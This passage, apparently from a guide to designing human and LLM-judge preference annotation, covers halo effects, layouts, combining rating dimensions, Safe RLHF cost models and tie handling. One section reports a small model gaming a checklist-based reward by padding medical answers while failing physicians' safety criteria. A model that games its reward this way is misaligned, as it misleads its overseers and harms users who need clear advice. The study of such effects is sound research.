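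The results for individual qualities were uneven. The correlation for the coherence of reviews rose from 0.08 to 0.52 with ten workers, but the correlation for the writing style of reviews fell from 0.52 to 0.33 with five. For profiles, the basic model estimated general quality best with six workers, and the full correction lowered the correlation for the "overall" rating from 0.58 to 0.38 with ten.

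Chance may account for much of this. The basic model's correlation for the general quality of reviews fell from 0.64 with seven workers to 0.31 with ten, although more workers should help. The comparison also leaves out a plain average of the scores, which most projects would use instead. On this evidence, the correction is too unreliable to justify choosing a combined pass.

Ramakrishna and colleagues use a model to estimate how each annotator mixes the dimensions. Suppose an annotator's clarity score is 70% clarity and 30% correctness. A response that deserves 2 for clarity and 5 for correctness then gets 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9 for clarity. If the model can estimate those weights, it can recover the deserved score of 2. It estimates the weights and the true scores together, using several people's ratings and measurable features of each item. This suits projects in which the same annotators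 rate many items, because each annotator needs a separate set of weights.

### One or two questions on a screen

Putting the questions on separate screens avoids the problem of answering them on different days, because the annotator answers both within a minute or so. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) had 77 workers each judge 50 sets of chatbot replies. The workers rated readability (whether a reply was fluent and easy to understand) and coherence (whether it fitted the conversation) by typing any number they liked. Some saw both questions on one screen, and others saw them on consecutive screens. Half the groups also saw an anchor, a standard reply with a stated value of 100.

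The anchor pulled ratings towards 100 in both layouts, but less with one question per screen. With both questions together, the average rating rose from 59 to 73. With separate screens it rose from 61 to 69, a little over half as much. Guidelines often include a scored example, so this is a practical risk. However, the anchor combined a number with a model answer, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

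The effect on consistency is harder to interpret. Santhanam and colleagues measured it with the intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 when raters agree about the differences between items:

| | Readability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions, no anchor | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Both questions, anchor | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Separate screens, no anchor | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Separate screens, anchor | 0.84 | 0.73 |

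Novikova and colleagues had earlier found that people were more consistent when they rated each quality individually. Here that was true in only one of four comparisons, and agreement on coherence fell sharply when workers judged it alone without an anchor. One possible reason is that coherence is vague, so workers who had just rated readability on the same screen used that rating as a guide and agreed about coherence because they agreed about readability. This kind of halo effect can raise agreement while making the labels less accurate, so a project shouldn't choose a layout on agreement alone. With only 18 to 22 people in each group, a few unusual raters could also have produced the low agreement on coherence.

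Workers took no longer when the two questions were on separate screens. They averaged 51 minutes without an anchor and 55 with one, compared with 55 and 66 minutes when both questions were on the same screen.

### How the layout changes labels and models

Kern and colleagues compared more layouts on a larger scale and trained models on the results. They asked 917 American crowdworkers whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither, and randomly assigned each worker to one of five versions of the task. Everyone read the same definitions and examples. In each version, three people labelled each of the same 3,000 tweets, and each person labelled up to 50.

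| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Separate passes, hate speech first | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Separate passes, offensive language first | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The share of tweets labeled offensive varied by more than seven percentage points across layouts, even though the tweets and definitions stayed the same. The one-screen layout produced the fewest labels for both hate speech and offensive language. Kern and colleagues suggest that some annotators ticked one box and moved on, although they could tick both. Seeing the two categories side by side may also have made annotators focus too much on the difference between them. The hate speech box always came first, and the team regrets not testing the reverse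 order.

The direction of the effect isn't consistent across experiments, though. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, summarized by Kern and colleagues, annotators with one screen labelled 40.0% of tweets as offensive, while those with two screens labelled 35.4% or 33.8%, depending on the order. A project can therefore expect its layout to change the labels, but it can't predict the direction from other experiments.

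The team trained BERT, a small 2018 language model often used for classification, on each set of labels. For offensive language, the model trained on one-screen labels did worst. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label, was 77.2% on test labels pooled from all five layouts, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. For hate speech, the five models scored between 68.1% and 70.4%, with the one-screen model in the middle. Training and testing on labels from the same layout gave no advantage. The team concluded that no layout was clearly best.

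The models differ much less than the labels do. This should reassure anyone who has already collected data in a single layout, at least for simple classifiers. The result may not carry over to preference labels, because a reward model learns finer distinctions than whether a tweet is offensive, and nobody in this experiment judged chatbot responses.

### Question order and fatigue

With separate passes, the last dimension always comes at the end of the job, a problem the other layouts share only in part. When Kern and colleagues used separate passes, annotators applied each label less often when it came second. Offensive language fell from 59.0% to 54.4% and hate speech from 33.5% to 31.8%. The team suspects fatigue.

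Largely the same group then tested whether labelling changes as a task goes on. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports that annotators became slightly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive. A tired annotator in that task could save effort by ticking nothing. In a preference task, the equivalent shortcut might be to pick the response on the left, or to call every pair equal if the guideline allows it. If clarity always comes last, annotators will take these shortcuts more often when labelling it, and clarity will seem harder to judge than it is.

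An item's label can also depend on the items before it. Beck describes a contrast effect in which annotators found a tweet less hateful when it followed a more hateful one. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports a similar observation from an annotator who scored how subjective texts were. After several highly subjective texts in a row, the next one seemed more objective than it otherwise would have. Separate passes may strengthen this contrast, because the annotator answers the same question about every item with the last answer fresh in mind.

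The usual remedy is to give each annotator the items in a different random order, which spreads the contrast effects over the dataset. Ito and Kashima shuffled their five questions for the same reason. In separate passes, half the annotators can start with one dimension and half with another. These methods don't remove the effects, but they keep them from concentrating on one item or dimension. If researchers also record the order, they can check afterwards whether a dimension's labels depended on its position.

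### One dimension at a time for LLM judges

Judging all dimensions together is also common with LLM judges. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), for example, recommends a prompt that has the judge score two responses from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness and then name the winner, all in one output. A language model writes these scores one after another, and each score becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next, so earlier scores could anchor later ones.

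In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024), GPT-4 scored news summaries on four qualities in one output. Its scores for coherence and for consistency with the article had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts' scores. Asking for the scores together may have contributed to this, but the comparison doesn't show how much, since a model that can't tell the two qualities apart would also give them similar scores in separate outputs.

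In a second experiment, Stureborg and colleagues isolated the effect of question position by moving coherence from first to fourth place in GPT-3.5's output and measuring how well its scores matched the experts' ranking. The correlation was 0.400 in first place and modestly lower in later places, at 0.391 in second, 0.359 in third and 0.368 in fourth.

Newer judges show less halo than those results suggest. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) examined twelve models that graded school essays. After adjusting for essay quality, judge severity and category difficulty, the study measured whether each judge's remaining errors were correlated across categories, which is closer to halo than a plain correlation between scores. When six of the cheaper models scored each category in a separate call, the median error correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the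 six. This test was exploratory and measured only halo, so the scores may have become more independent without becoming more accurate.

Sunkavalli also compared the judges with two trained human raters on two sets of English essays. On the first set, the median judge had a halo score of 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the human raters. On the second, the median judge scored 0.37 and the human raters 0.53 and 0.59. The planned comparison had suggested more halo in the judges, but it used different essays and rubrics for people and machines. The human raters' scores also changed considerably when the analysis included the judges, so halo scores from different studies aren't comparable. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved, but there is no good evidence that current judges have more halo than trained people.

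The broadest recent test suggests that judging each dimension in a separate request doesn't solve the larger problems with LLM judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of human-labelled items, once with a separate request for each dimension and once with the whole rubric in a single request. They mainly aimed to compare these judges with cheap classifiers that return only probabilities, and their conclusions were the same in both modes. In both modes, the judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels on all seven sets that used graded scales. When one of the classifiers was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same answer 96.0% of the time with separate requests and 96.8% with the whole rubric, so the presence of other questions in the prompt isn't the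 main cause of these shared errors.

The separate requests cost about 1.8 times as much for the OpenAI and Google models and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek's, although a change in how a third-party service routed the requests may have affected DeepSeek's figure.

Tests like this can understate the benefit of separate judging if the human labels also show a halo effect. Rao and Callison-Burch note that correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.94 in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 ratings. Some of that correlation is legitimate, because a wrong answer is rarely helpful. But if annotators let one score determine the other, a judge that properly separated the two qualities would score lower for disagreeing with them.

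### Choosing a design

Reading time has the biggest effect on how long annotation takes. If a pair takes *R* seconds to read and each of *D* questions takes *J* seconds to answer, a combined pass takes *R* + *DJ* seconds per pair and separate passes take *D*(*R* + *J*). The sky pair, with 20 seconds of reading and three questions of 10 seconds each, takes 50 seconds in a combined pass and 90 in separate passes. Two long legal drafts that take 20 minutes to read and a minute per question take 23 minutes in a combined pass and 63 in separate passes. Separate passes are practical for short responses but rarely for long ones. Separate screens are a good compromise for long responses, because the annotator still remembers the text when the second question appears.

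The money saved on a combined pass can pay for more annotators, which often reduces error by more than the halo effect adds. Suppose one person's rating has a random error with a variance of 1, and the combined design costs half as much, as it did for Ito and Kashima. The average of five separate ratings has an error variance of 0.20. Averaging ten combined ratings lowers that to 0.10, but any bias the annotators share remains, and its square adds to the error. The combined design is therefore more accurate as long as the shared bias is below the square root of 0.10, or about 0.32 of a point. With 50 separate ratings against 100 combined ones, the limit drops to 0.10 of a point, so separation becomes more worthwhile as the number of labels per item grows. Most preference projects collect no more than five labels per item, so random error is usually the larger problem.

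How a project will use the scores matters as much as their accuracy. If a team wants to know which qualities have improved, as OpenAI's summarization team did, halo can make progress on one look like progress on all of them. Judging each dimension separately is worth the extra work in such cases, and when each dimension will train its own reward model. If the project will only average the scores into one preference, a rater's general impression does little harm because it doesn't change the average. But if one striking quality influences the scores for the others, it gets more weight than the rubric assigns it.

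A project can also check how distinct the dimensions are by having people judge a small sample one dimension at a time. If two dimensions still correlate above 0.9, either their definitions overlap or the responses don't differ in the ways the rubric is meant to distinguish, and separate passes over the full dataset would mostly produce duplicate labels. If the correlation is low in the sample but high in a combined pass, a halo effect is the likely cause and separate passes should help.

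Assigning different annotators to different dimensions is most useful when the dimensions need different skills. A physicist can check the claim about violet light, while ordinary readers can better judge whether the explanation is clear. This design also prevents an annotator's rating on one dimension from anchoring their rating on the next. However, differences between annotators can look like differences between dimensions. If the person who rates clarity is strict and the person who rates correctness is lenient, every response will seem more correct than clear. The problem is larger with LLM judges, since Sunkavalli found that the harshest and most lenient of the twelve judges differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Pairwise comparisons mostly avoid the problem because a strict annotator is equally strict with both responses.

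Kern and colleagues recommend using more than one layout in the same project, so that the quirks of a single layout don't affect every label. Most preference projects could collect the bulk of their data in a combined pass, with the questions shuffled, and have a few hundred of the same pairs judged one dimension at a time. Comparing the two sets of labels for those pairs would show how much the layout changes them before the project commits the rest of its budget.

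## Combining several dimensions into one preference

Separate scores for correctness, completeness and clarity describe a response well, but a reward model or a leaderboard usually needs a single winner. Suppose an annotator gives our two explanations of the blue sky these scores:

| | Correctness | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Response B | 5 | 5 | 4 |

If the project adds up the scores, B wins by 14 to 13. If it uses a priority order with clarity ahead of completeness, A wins, because the two are tied on correctness. If it asks the annotator for an overall preference, the annotator could choose either. It could also train one model per dimension and combine the models' scores later. All of these methods require somebody to decide how much clarity should count, and they differ mainly in who decides and when.

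### Asking for an overall preference as well

Many projects collect judgments on individual dimensions and an overall preference together. HelpSteer annotators rate the dimensions first and choose a winner last. *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) used the opposite order. Listeners heard an English recording and two Japanese versions of it, and first chose the better version overall, with no ties allowed. They then chose the better version, or a tie, on each of five dimensions: the speaker's voice, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults. The instructions warned that a version could win overall and still lose on an individual dimension.

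The researchers tested whether listeners' answers on the five dimensions predict their overall choice. For each dimension, they subtracted the votes for B from the votes for A and divided by the number of listeners, then added the five results with equal weights. For example, if all three listeners prefer A's timing, two prefer B's emotion and everything else is a tie, the total is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, which favours A. On 302 comparisons, this sum predicted the majority's overall choice with 93.0% accuracy. A model with a separate weight for each dimension reached 92.1%. On English–Spanish recordings, where listeners agreed less, the equal-weight sum reached 82.6%.

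Based on the counts of unanimous and split votes, one listener picked at random would match the majority about 86.5% of the time on the Japanese items and 82.5% on the Spanish ones. The sum therefore did clearly better than a single listener in Japanese but no better in Spanish.

Huo and colleagues caution that their result doesn't prove the five dimensions are exhaustive, or that people reach an overall preference by adding them up equally. The same listeners chose an overall winner before judging the dimensions, so a halo effect could have raised the figure. In the study's separate test set, 55% of the dimension judgements were ties, so on average only about two of the five dimensions separated a pair. When so few dimensions differ, equal and unequal weights will usually pick the same winner. A rubric whose dimensions often conflict would be a harder test of equal weighting.

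For training, the overall judgement may be enough. In their 2024 experiments, Wang and colleagues trained one reward model to predict all five HelpSteer ratings and another to predict only helpfulness, which in that rubric is the overall score. The helpfulness model scored 93.0 on RewardBench and the five-rating model 92.4. This is a small difference on a benchmark where the leading models already scored between about 92 and 94, and which strong models have since saturated. The five-rating model did better in the hardest category, by 85.5 to 84.2. The main advantage of the helpfulness model is that it produces one number, so nobody has to choose weights for five outputs that may conflict.

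The disadvantage of an overall label is that it doesn't record the annotator's reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared language models' explanations with those of HelpSteer3 annotators and found that 20–30% of the models' correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. A model that matches the overall labels may therefore still be applying the wrong criteria.

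### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each dimension's score *s* by a weight *w* and adds the results:

$$S = w_1s_1 + w_2s_2 + \dots + w_Ks_K$$

A project can easily inspect the weights and change them without collecting new labels. But a dimension's actual influence on the combined preference may differ from its assigned weight, for two reasons.

The first problem is that criteria can overlap. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that some criteria are essential and others minor, and that several may describe the same property of a response. If a rubric splits clarity into organization and readability but keeps correctness as a single criterion, weighting all three equally gives clarity twice the influence of correctness.

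The second is that annotators and judges use more of the range on some scales than on others. Suppose correct responses average 5 for correctness and incorrect ones 1, while clear responses average 4.5 for clarity and unclear ones 3.5. In an equal-weight sum, an error lowers the total by four points and poor clarity by only one. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this gap between the averages the "reward gain" in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. A dimension's effective weight is its nominal weight multiplied by its gain.

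Rescaling each dimension so that all the gains are equal made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it with an LLM judge, using the true labels to calculate the gains. On one dataset, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. One cause is that dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that dimension. In the example above, rescaling would make a random half-point error in clarity count four times as much as one in correctness. The team got better results by limiting how far any single criterion could separate two responses.

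Even with well-chosen weights, a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. That is reasonable for clarity and length, but not when one failure makes the whole response useless. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) demonstrates this problem in medical advice by training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on rewards from an LLM judge that checked a list of criteria and took a weighted sum. The model's score on such lists rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. It answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

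The researchers could see the incentive before any training, when they edited the original model's answers. Naming an extra medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. They then grouped the criteria, without rewording them, into blocks that counted only if an answer met every criterion. This recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Asking the judge for one score for the whole list recovered nearly 40%, which gives some support to overall judgements. Shortening the answers by 42% didn't help.

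LLM judges did all the scoring in this study, including on the physicians' criteria. The damage varied by subject, as judges given no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers but the trained model's writing.

Other evidence suggests that the combination rule matters less. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judgements fixed and changed only how they were combined. Neither weighting the criteria nor arranging them in a hierarchy gave consistent improvements. But *MatrixReward* (2026) replaced the weighted average with a measure of how close each response comes to ideal profiles, and its mean score across four benchmarks was 63.0, compared with 59.8 for the weighted average.

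One explanation is that the rule for combining dimensions has more effect in training than in evaluation. Ordinary responses that meet more of the criteria are usually better, so different rules rank them similarly. But training teaches a model to produce whatever scores well under the rule in use, including responses that a different rule would reject. If so, a weighted sum that ranks existing responses well could still be a poor training reward.

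### Strict priority orders

A strict priority order keeps minor strengths from making up for a serious failure. The project compares two responses on the most important dimension and moves to the next only if they tie. *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation* (2026), which is about ranking applicants, calls this the lexicographic rule and contrasts it with scoring rules that allow trade-offs.

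With whole-number scores from 1 to 5 on three dimensions, a strict order picks the same winners as a weighted sum with weights of 25, 5 and 1. A one-point lead on the first dimension is worth 25, while the largest possible leads on the other two are worth 20 + 4 = 24. Few people would choose such extreme weights on purpose. If the scores are averages over several annotators, exact ties on the first dimension become rare, so that dimension alone determines almost every preference.

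A strict order therefore works best when the top dimension is a simple pass or fail. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong et al., 2024) used accuracy in roughly this way in its guideline for judging helpfulness. A response that answers the question correctly beats one that doesn't, and if both fail, the annotator marks the pair as invalid. Annotators then consider how informative and concise the responses are and how well they follow instructions. The guideline treats safety as an independent dimension, outside this order.

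### Separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness

Safety gets this treatment because it often conflicts with the other dimensions in the rubric. Ji and colleagues give the example of a request for instructions to make a bomb, where a more accurate, informative and obedient response is also more dangerous. An annotator who has to give one overall preference must weigh safety against the other dimensions on every such item, and another annotator may weigh them differently.

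In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe or unsafe. They then ranked the responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so they didn't have to decide how to weigh one against the other. If the question is how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

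The team also had annotators label responses from the first round with a single overall preference. Annotators agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on harmlessness. When the researchers inspected a sample of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels but under 80% of the overall preference labels.

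These figures support asking separate questions, though they aren't directly comparable. If agreement on helpfulness and agreement on harmlessness were independent, two annotators would agree on both only about 46% of the time. The separate design also needed more explanation. The team learned in early consultations that annotators could find the artificial split hard to understand, so it wrote two guides with examples. After a test, it kept only 70 of about 200 candidate annotators.

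Each set of labels then trained its own model. The reward model learned from the helpfulness labels with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The cost model learned to give more harmful responses higher scores, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. Its loss for a more harmful response *y*<sub>h</sub> and a less harmful response *y*<sub>l</sub> has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log\sigma\big(C(y_h)-C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_hC(y_h)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_lC(y_l)\big)$$

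Here *C* is the cost, and *s* is +1 for a response the annotator marked unsafe and −1 for a safe one. The first term ranks the two responses, and the other two push the cost above zero for unsafe responses and below zero for safe ones. The comparison alone couldn't make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe, because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero.

The two scores are combined only when the chatbot is trained. Dai and colleagues maximized the average reward while requiring the average cost to stay below a limit. The training objective is a weighted sum of the two scores, the reward minus the cost multiplied by a weight λ. This weight rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below.

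The team compared the adjustable weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, very high and very low fixed weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 also did worse than the adjustable weight.

Separate labels let the developers set the trade-off between helpfulness and safety in one place, the limit on cost, but they don't remove the disagreement about what that trade-off should be. Dai and colleagues set the limit at 0 in the first round of training and at −3 in the next two.

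Because the limit applies to the average, very safe responses to some prompts can still offset harmful responses to others. Nine responses with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +5 average −4, which is within the stricter limit. The team originally stated the goal as a limit on every response but found that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticizes the comparison term in the cost model because it forces a higher cost on one of two harmless responses. The other two terms reduce this problem, since costs of −1 and −3 would rank the responses and still mark both as safe. But the difference between those costs has no practical meaning if both responses are harmless, and it still affects the average cost that training controls. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* instead trains its cost model on labels for individual responses.

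Ji and colleagues later collected both a single overall preference and separate preferences for each dimension on the same pairs, and trained three chatbots on each kind of label. In all six comparisons, the chatbots trained on separate labels had win rates against their starting models that were 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points higher than those of the chatbots trained on single labels. However, the team used ordinary RLHF with the single labels and Safe RLHF with the separate ones, so the gain could come from the labels, the training method or both.

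Anyone who reuses such data has to keep the two sets of labels together. In one published example, two responses both explain how to break into a government database, and the helpfulness label favours one of them. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels would learn to prefer better instructions for the crime.

### Voting by person or by dimension

With several annotators, the result can also depend on the order in which a project combines their labels. Suppose three people compare the sky explanations on three dimensions, and each prefers the response that wins on more of them:

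| | Correctness | Completeness | Clarity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A | A | B | A |
| Annotator 2 | A | B | A | A |
| Annotator 3 | B | B | B | B |
| **Majority** | **A** | **B** | **B** | **A** |

A vote on the overall preferences picks A by two to one. If the project votes on each dimension first, B wins by two dimensions to one, taking completeness and clarity. Political scientists call this reversal the Ostrogorski paradox. It happens because annotator 3 prefers B on everything, which counts as three votes in the dimension tally but only one in the overall tally. An equal-weight sum of all nine labels also picks B, by five to four. A strict order that puts correctness first, and uses the other dimensions only to break ties, picks A.

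A team that wants to predict which response most people would choose should take a vote across the annotators' overall preferences. If it wants the best estimate of each quality, it should first combine the annotators' labels within each dimension. This is the only option when different specialists judge different dimensions, because nobody has judged the whole response. The team should decide whether to combine annotators or dimensions first before it sees the results.

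### When the dimensions form a cycle

The next problem can arise with a single annotator who makes no mistakes. Add a third explanation of the sky, C, and suppose the three dimensions rank the responses in rotation:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A | B | C |
| Completeness | B | C | A |
| Clarity | C | A | B |

If an annotator prefers whichever response wins on more dimensions, their preferences can form a cycle. For example, they might prefer A to B for correctness and clarity, B to C for correctness and completeness, and C to A for completeness and clarity. A reward model can't represent all three preferences, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. A Bradley–Terry model fits these labels best by giving all three responses the same score and predicting a 50% chance for every pair. It therefore learns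 nothing about which response is better, even though the annotator followed a clear rule every time.

A weighted sum can't produce a cycle, because each response gets its own total before any comparison. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, all three responses here total six. A strict priority order can't produce one either, unless the guideline tells annotators to ignore small differences. Suppose half a point of correctness counts as a tie, and the responses have these scores:

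| | Correctness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 |
| B | 4.5 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 5 |

B beats A on clarity and C beats B on clarity, but A beats C on correctness.

These cycles can't appear in data with only one pair per prompt, such as HelpSteer3. Dai and colleagues collected three to six responses per prompt and formed every possible pair, so data like theirs can be checked for cycles. Annotators who rank all the responses at once, as InstructGPT's annotators did, can't record a cycle, but they still need the guideline to specify which dimension takes priority when dimensions conflict.

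## What to tell annotators about ties and equally acceptable responses

Suppose an annotator has read both explanations of the blue sky and can't name a winner. A single "tie" button would cover at least five situations, and a guideline should treat them differently:

| Situation | Example | What a guideline can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Both good | Both explanations are correct and clear | A "both good" label |
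| Both bad | Both claim that the sky reflects the sea | A "neither is valid" label, with a standard for using it |
| No visible difference | The explanations differ by two words | A "no difference" label, or a check that removes near-duplicates beforehand |
| Trade-off | A is clearer and B is more complete | A priority order, or a "trade-off" label that names the two dimensions |
| Not enough knowledge | The annotator doesn't know how well eyes see violet | Time to look it up, then a "can't judge" option that sends the pair to someone else |

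An annotator's reason for marking a tie matters because projects that train on ties normally use them to bring the two responses' scores closer together. That makes sense for two good explanations of a physics problem, but it is a mistake if the annotator marked a tie because the physics was too hard, since one of the explanations may be false.

Two bad responses may not be equally bad. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for AI-generated video on clips labeled pass or fail. They treated two passing clips as tied, but not two failing ones, because one failing clip may show a far more deformed body than the other.

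When annotators choose a tie because of a trade-off, the rubric usually lacks a rule for it. If they keep reporting that clarity and completeness cancel out, the guideline's author can add a rule for that conflict. A plain tie button wouldn't reveal the missing rule because it doesn't record the reason for the tie.

Annotators who lack the knowledge to judge a response should do research before they label it. Liu and colleagues required annotators to use a search engine for factual claims and to have an LLM run any code. In the 2024 HelpSteer project, annotators could skip tasks they were unable to rate.

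When people have a tie option, they use it often. *TODO* (2024) reports that 29.4% of the votes in one published Chatbot Arena dataset are ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds a median tie rate of 11.4% among model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, rising to 21.1% for the most evenly matched pairs. The higher rate for closely matched models suggests that voters use the option sensibly.

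### The case for forced choice

Guidelines for preference data typically exclude ties (*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, 2024). Wang and colleagues (2024) excluded them to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences. They later applied the same rule to the LLM judges they trained, which had to choose between two responses even after giving them the same helpfulness score.

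Their main evidence is the result mentioned earlier, that 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores still had a consistent preference. Some of those preferences must be real, because two responses can both deserve a 4 out of 5 and still differ in quality.

But "consistent" here only means that the final label wasn't zero, which can happen by chance. If annotators who see no difference toss a coin between "slightly better" for one response and for the other, three of them will all agree a quarter of the time. With four annotators, the project keeps the three labels that agree most, and the result is a preference 62.5% of the time. With five, at least three labels always match, so the result is always a preference. The dataset has three to five annotators per item, so chance could explain a good part of the 45.5%. Under the guideline, annotators also had to choose the shorter response if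 they saw a tie, which creates agreement without any difference in quality.

A direct experiment gives better support. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2021) asked crowdworkers which of two web pages was more relevant to a search query. In one version of the task, workers had to choose a page. In the other, they could also call the pages equivalent, and did so 39% of the time.

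Trained assessors had already graded the pages. Each set of twelve had four pages from each of three grades, so only 27% of the possible pairs had equal grades. Workers must have called at least some pairs equivalent even though the assessors had graded the two pages differently. Wang and colleagues call this fence-sitting.

Agreement between workers was also higher under forced choice. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.50 without the tie option and 0.25 with it. Workers may also have looked more closely when they had to choose, since they spent longer on each pair (34 seconds against 32), but the difference is small.

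Hui and Berberich then combined the workers' votes and checked whether the results for any three pages formed a consistent ranking. They did 96% of the time under forced choice and 75% of the time when ties were allowed. Part of this gap comes from the format, because random labels would form a consistent ranking 75% of the time with two options but only 48% with three. Forced choice still did better after adjusting for chance, covering 84% of the distance from chance to perfect consistency, compared with 52% when ties were allowed.

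Nearly all the inconsistency involved ties. Sets of three with no tie were consistent 98% of the time, but sets with two or more ties were consistent only 32% of the time. Small differences that workers ignore one at a time can add up, as in the earlier example of half-point gaps in correctness.

Forced choice can also preserve weak preferences. If 55% of people lean towards the better response without being sure, a few hundred forced votes will reveal that lean, while a tie option would hide much of it. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) simulated observers who answered "no preference" whenever a difference was below a threshold. Counting each such answer as half a vote for each side made the estimates more precise but made real differences look too small. This argument is strongest for leaderboards with many votes, because a dataset with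 three labels per pair has too few votes to detect a 55% lean.

### What forced labels contain when there is no difference

An annotator who sees no difference still has to choose an option, and the choice may depend on the position of the responses. In the 2024 HelpSteer data, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Most of the gap is in the weakest labels, with annotators rating the second response slightly better in 18.5% of pairs and the first slightly better in 14.8%.

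Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may have preferred the second response more often because they read it last, or because stronger models supplied more of the second responses. The second response also came out ahead in the separate helpfulness scores, by 39.3% to 33.9%, which fits the stronger-models explanation but could also result from the reading order.

The distribution of the labels suggests that annotators had a habit of choosing the last response. The second response won 25% more often than the first among "slightly better" labels, but only about 6% more often among the two stronger labels combined. Better models in second place should have increased the strong preferences too, whereas a habit of choosing the last response would mostly affect close pairs. This evidence is only suggestive, because a small difference in model quality could also show up mostly in close pairs.

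Randomizing which response comes first turns a consistent bias toward one position into noise, though the noise remains in the labels. A project can measure the bias by showing annotators a few hundred pairs in both orders.

Lian and colleagues object to forced choice mainly because it adds noise. When two videos are about equally good, they argue, annotators have to break the tie subjectively, and the reward model learns from those choices. They don't consider a tie button a full solution, because it is hard to define how small a difference has to be to count as a tie. They therefore ask annotators to judge one video at a time, giving it a pass or fail on a specific quality such as physical plausibility.

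Five annotators tried both pass-or-fail labels and comparisons. They agreed 77.3% of the time on pass-or-fail labels and 54.7% on comparisons, or 0.49 and 0.35 after correction for chance. These figures support pass-or-fail labels, but they probably don't test forced choice, because the comparison task seems to have offered more than a choice of winner. If the percentages are the usual averages over pairs of annotators, the corrected score for comparisons implies that random answers would have matched only about 30% of the time, which is possible only with four or more answer options.

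*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that if annotators see some pairs as tied and choose at random when forced, a reward model trained on their choices misestimates how strong their other preferences are. Random choices at least favour neither side in the long run, but a shared habit, such as preferring the second response or the longer one, doesn't average out, and the reward model learns it as if it were quality.

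On balance, forced choice suits projects that collect many labels per pair and randomize the order of the responses. A tie option is more useful when each pair gets only three to five labels, as long as the guideline distinguishes the kinds of tie and the project monitors how often each annotator uses them.

### Preferring the shorter response

HelpSteer3 has no tie option. Under its guideline, annotators who consider two responses tied should slightly prefer the shorter one, and use their own judgement if the lengths are equal. Another passage in the guideline permits a preference based on length but does not require it.

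Suppose three annotators find the sky explanations equally good. If they choose at random, they will usually disagree, and Wang and colleagues will leave the pair out of training. If they follow the rule, all three will choose A, the shorter explanation, and record −1. Because the labels agree, the pair passes every filter and enters training as an example of A being better, even though none of the annotators thought it was.

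The rule gives every annotator the same answer, prevents the order of the responses from deciding the result, and reflects a reasonable view that readers shouldn't spend time on words that add nothing. The strength-weighted loss also gives "slightly better" labels the least weight. The preferred responses were still longer on average, so the rule didn't make the dataset favour brevity overall.

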